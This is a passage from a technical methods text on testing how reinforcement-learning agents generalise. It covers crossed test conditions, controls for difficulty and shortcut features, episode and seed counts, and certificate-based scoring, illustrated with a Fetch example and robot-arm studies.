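| Measured success | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

All three rules predict far more than 0.20 for the last pair, so the conclusion does not depend on which rule is used, though it can when the effect is smaller.

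Studies of robot arms have supported different rules for how the effects of changes combine. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested all 21 pairs of seven changes in simulation. For 16 pairs, the success rate was within 6% of the rate with the harder change alone. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) varied object position, table height and camera position together on a real arm and found that the losses from each change roughly added up. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of six changes in simulation, with 2,000 trials per condition, and concluded that changes consistently did more harm together than expected from their separate effects.

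The last two results are compatible. Writing s for the success rate, the measure that Fei and colleagues use has the same sign as:

s(both) × s(neither) − s(first only) × s(second only)

This is zero when the remaining proportions multiply. When losses add, it is negative, because addition always predicts a lower success rate than multiplication. In the invented example, layout and instruction give 0.55 × 0.95 − 0.90 × 0.60, or about −0.02, even though their losses add exactly. A negative value therefore does not show that two changes together reduce success by more than the sum of their separate losses. The results from Xie and colleagues conflict with both of the others, perhaps because the policies and the sizes of the changes differed.

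### New combinations and untrained values

The eight conditions isolate what changes, but they don't control for how far each change is from training. In the example, the new layout rearranges familiar objects, while the new instruction combines a colour and a shape that the agent has only had to fetch separately. The larger drop in performance on the new instruction might therefore reflect its greater distance from training rather than a special difficulty with instructions.

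To separate the two questions, the researcher can test a new combination and an untrained value for each factor:

| Factor | Some of the training values | New combination | Untrained value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Two objects in a small or large room; three in a small room | Three objects in a large room | Four objects |
| Instruction | "Red ball", "red box", "blue key" | "Red key" | "Orange key" |
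| Colours | Grey floor with white or green walls; brown floor with white walls | Brown floor with green walls | Black floor |

The new combinations test systematicity, and the untrained values test extrapolation. A failure with an orange key would be less informative than a failure with four objects, because the agent has had no chance to learn what "orange" means.

The table includes boxes, while the standard Fetch has only keys and balls. Without boxes, if red keys were withheld, every red target in training would be a ball, and the agent could learn to ignore the shape whenever the mission mentioned red.

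Crossing three settings for each factor (trained, new combination and untrained) requires 27 conditions. Running the eight-condition design twice, first with new combinations and then with untrained values, requires only 15, because both runs share the condition where nothing changes. The smaller design leaves out mixtures, such as a new combination of colours with an untrained number of objects.

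Before testing, the researcher should confirm that each individual value in the new combinations appeared in training. This check should cover what the agent observed, not only the environment's settings, because an object may have stayed outside the agent's view. Each value must also have played the same role in training as it does in the test. If red objects appeared in training but no mission mentioned "red", a mission containing "red key" would test a word the agent had not been trained on.

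Liao and colleagues trained a robot arm with objects in two diagonally opposite quarters of a table, then tested it across the whole table. In the other two quarters, the left-right and front-back coordinates were both familiar, but their combination was new. They also trained the arm at table heights of 1 and 3 inches and tested it at a new height of 2 inches. Liao and colleagues call both changes out of distribution, but in Kirk and colleagues' terms, the first is combinatorial interpolation and the second is ordinary interpolation.

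Performance was most sensitive to the object's position and least sensitive to the table's height. This fits the idea that new combinations are harder, but the changes also differed in size. Liao and colleagues point out that they moved the object by about 6 inches and the table by only 1 inch.

### Controls for difficulty and guessing

The condition with a new instruction and new colours may simply be harder than the others. For example, a red key might be almost invisible on a new red floor. To check this, the researcher can train specialist agents in each test condition, like the control agents in Amidar.

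Suppose these specialists have a success rate of 0.95 in the first four conditions of the table, but only 0.65 with a new instruction and new colours. The original agent falls short of them by 0.35 with a new instruction, 0.10 with new colours and 0.45 with both. Since 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45, combining the changes adds no further loss. If the specialists instead score 0.95 with both changes too, the agent's shortfall there is 0.75, and the extra 0.30 is a failure of generalisation.

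A specialist's failure is harder to interpret because its training may have gone wrong. A shortest-path program can show that the task is possible, but not whether the key is visible in the image, which human players can help check.

A random policy again provides the baseline, which is a success rate of one third if the agent picks among three objects. The invented agent's scores of 0.20 and 0.15 are below that, so it must be running out of time or favouring the wrong objects. Low scores can also hide the effect of further changes, because the score of an agent that already fails almost every time can't fall much further.

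An agent can also appear to handle new wording because it ignores the instructions. Fei and colleagues found that one robot policy, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded 81.5% of the time when they reworded its instructions, down from 97.1%. When they left the instructions blank, its success on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually picked up the original object. A test for a Fetch agent should therefore include some rooms with a blank mission and others where only the mission has changed.

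The researcher should also list features that might have predicted reward in training and, for each one, create a test condition in which it no longer does, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. For "fetch a red key", a useful room contains a red key, a red ball and a blue key. An agent that follows only colour will often choose the ball, while one that follows only shape will often choose the blue key. The researcher should therefore record which object the agent picks up, as well as whether it succeeds.

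### How many episodes and training runs

Estimates of success depend on which episodes the agent happens to play. The extra loss is especially uncertain because it combines four success rates, each with its own error. With n episodes in each condition, the standard error is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) ÷ n over the four rates p. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an approximate 95% interval:

| Episodes per condition | Layout drop of 0.05 | Extra loss of 0.30 |
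|---|---|---|
| 20 | ± 0.16 | ± 0.33 |
| 100 | ± 0.07 | ± 0.15 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.02 | ± 0.05 |

A hundred episodes are enough to detect the extra loss, but not the small effect of a new layout. Using the same rooms with old and new colours can reduce the uncertainty, because differences between rooms then partly cancel out.

More episodes cannot show whether another agent trained in the same way would behave similarly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single training seed an anecdote. For n training runs, it gives the interval

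mean ± t × s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation between runs and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. Suppose five agents have extra losses of 0.22, 0.41, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.38. Their mean is 0.30, with an interval of ± 0.12. Using only the first three gives ± 0.24, and using only the first two gives ± 1.21, which is useless for a difference between success rates.

Real training runs show similar improvements. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the interval was about ± 90% of the mean score with two runs, ± 40% with three and ± 22% with five. Runs beyond five usually narrowed it only slightly. However, a narrow interval from three runs may be luck: on two tasks, the first few runs happened to agree, which made the interval narrower with three runs than with 20.

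*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains each method with 50 seeds, pairs the runs that share a seed, and averages the 50 differences between methods. It estimates the uncertainty in that average with the bootstrap, which does not require the scores to follow a bell curve. This involves drawing 50 pairs at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculating the average. The paper repeats this 50,000 times to measure how much the average varies.

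The same paper calculates that if all 50 runs succeed, the true success rate for new runs could still be as low as 92.9%. For five successes out of five, its formula gives a lower limit of only 57%. These limits matter for systematicity because so few of Liška's networks learned to combine their lookup tables. The researcher should report individual runs as well as the average, since an average of 0.50 could come from ten mediocre agents or from five perfect ones and five that always fail.

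The eight conditions also give seven possible effects: three single changes, three pairs and one triple. Even if none of them were real, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero, assuming independent errors. Using 99.3% intervals instead lowers this chance to about 5%.

### What a crossed design cannot settle

A crossed design tests only the factors that the researcher thought to vary. If every Fetch test uses the same step limit, the tests cannot reveal an agent that always wastes time but finishes just before the limit. Some factors are outside the environment. Wibowo and colleagues consider changes to how a policy runs, such as rounding the network's outputs to save computation, and none of the studies they reviewed had tested such changes.

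Each added yes-or-no factor also doubles the number of conditions, so ten factors require 1,024 conditions and produce 1,023 possible effects. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026), which concerns business experiments, notes that researchers often test only a fraction of the conditions and assume that few of the effects matter.

This assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose the Fetch researcher tests only the condition with no changes and the three conditions with two changes each. These four conditions include every pairing of settings, as do the pair-coverage training sets in the robot experiments. The two conditions with new layouts average (0.55 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.675, and the two with old layouts average (0.95 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.575. New layouts appear to raise success by 0.10, but they actually lower it by 0.05. The error arises because the condition with the large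 extra loss, which scored 0.20, has an old layout.

Choosing trials one at a time, based on earlier results, can also reduce the number needed. Liao and colleagues first tested all 2,331 combinations of task and setting on their robot, at about a minute each. They then used the results to simulate a researcher limited to 100 trials. After 30 random trials, a statistical model predicted the scores for the remaining settings, and the researcher next tested the setting that would be most informative. This typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. The method works best when nearby settings have similar scores, so it could still miss an isolated failure.

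### Scoring agents with learned certificates

A success rate does not show where in an episode an agent went wrong. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, June 2026) proposes checking every step with a certificate, a function that measures progress towards the goal.

Their method requires an ordered family of tasks. For example, a car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and its starting point moves a fixed distance to the left from each task to the next. The certificate assigns a number to every combination of state and task, subject to four conditions:

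1. The number is zero or higher in safe states along the demonstrations.
2. It falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the car reaches the goal.
3. It is lower at the start of each task than at the goal of the previous one.
4. It is negative in unsafe states.

If the number starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.5 per step, it can fall at most 20 times without becoming negative. A route that satisfies the conditions therefore reaches the goal within 20 steps without passing through an unsafe state. Subramanian and colleagues prove that every demonstration with a valid certificate completes its task safely.

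The researchers train a recurrent network to approximate the certificate. A planner supplies examples of successful routes and crashes from the first four or five tasks, and training penalises the network whenever its outputs violate one of the conditions. The researchers then run each agent on 6 or 15 later tasks and calculate the percentage of its steps that violate the conditions.

They compared ten algorithms, counting variants, on tasks that included driving a car and moving robot arms. Algorithms with fewer violations generally solved more of the unseen tasks. Without obstacles, two methods designed for generalisation, GenRL and VariBAD, consistently had few violations. With obstacles, most algorithms did badly, and some runs had violation rates above 90%.

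Part of this agreement comes from how the score is calculated. After a collision, every remaining step counts as a violation, so an agent that crashes early gets a high violation rate because it failed. The comparison would be more convincing if it also showed that violations before a crash predicted failure.

The proof applies to demonstrations with an exact certificate, but the scores come from a network that approximates the certificate on tasks it never trained on. The network therefore has to extrapolate to later tasks, just like the agents it evaluates. Its outputs also have to keep falling from task to task without becoming negative, and training on five tasks does not ensure that they stay high enough to fall over 15 more. If the network gets this wrong, the test could record violations even for a perfect agent.

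The method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that an agent can never leave an unsafe state, and that a planner can supply demonstrations. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that good demonstrations may be unavailable in complex environments and that the training tasks must represent the wider family. Fetch's missions have no natural order, so the third condition would be arbitrary for them.

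A certificate can help locate the step where an agent stopped making progress, but identifying which kind of generalisation failed still depends on the choice of tasks. The car experiments move the start, the goal or both. Moving the start changes the state, and moving the goal changes the reward. Comparing violations across these three versions and the original task would give a small crossed design.
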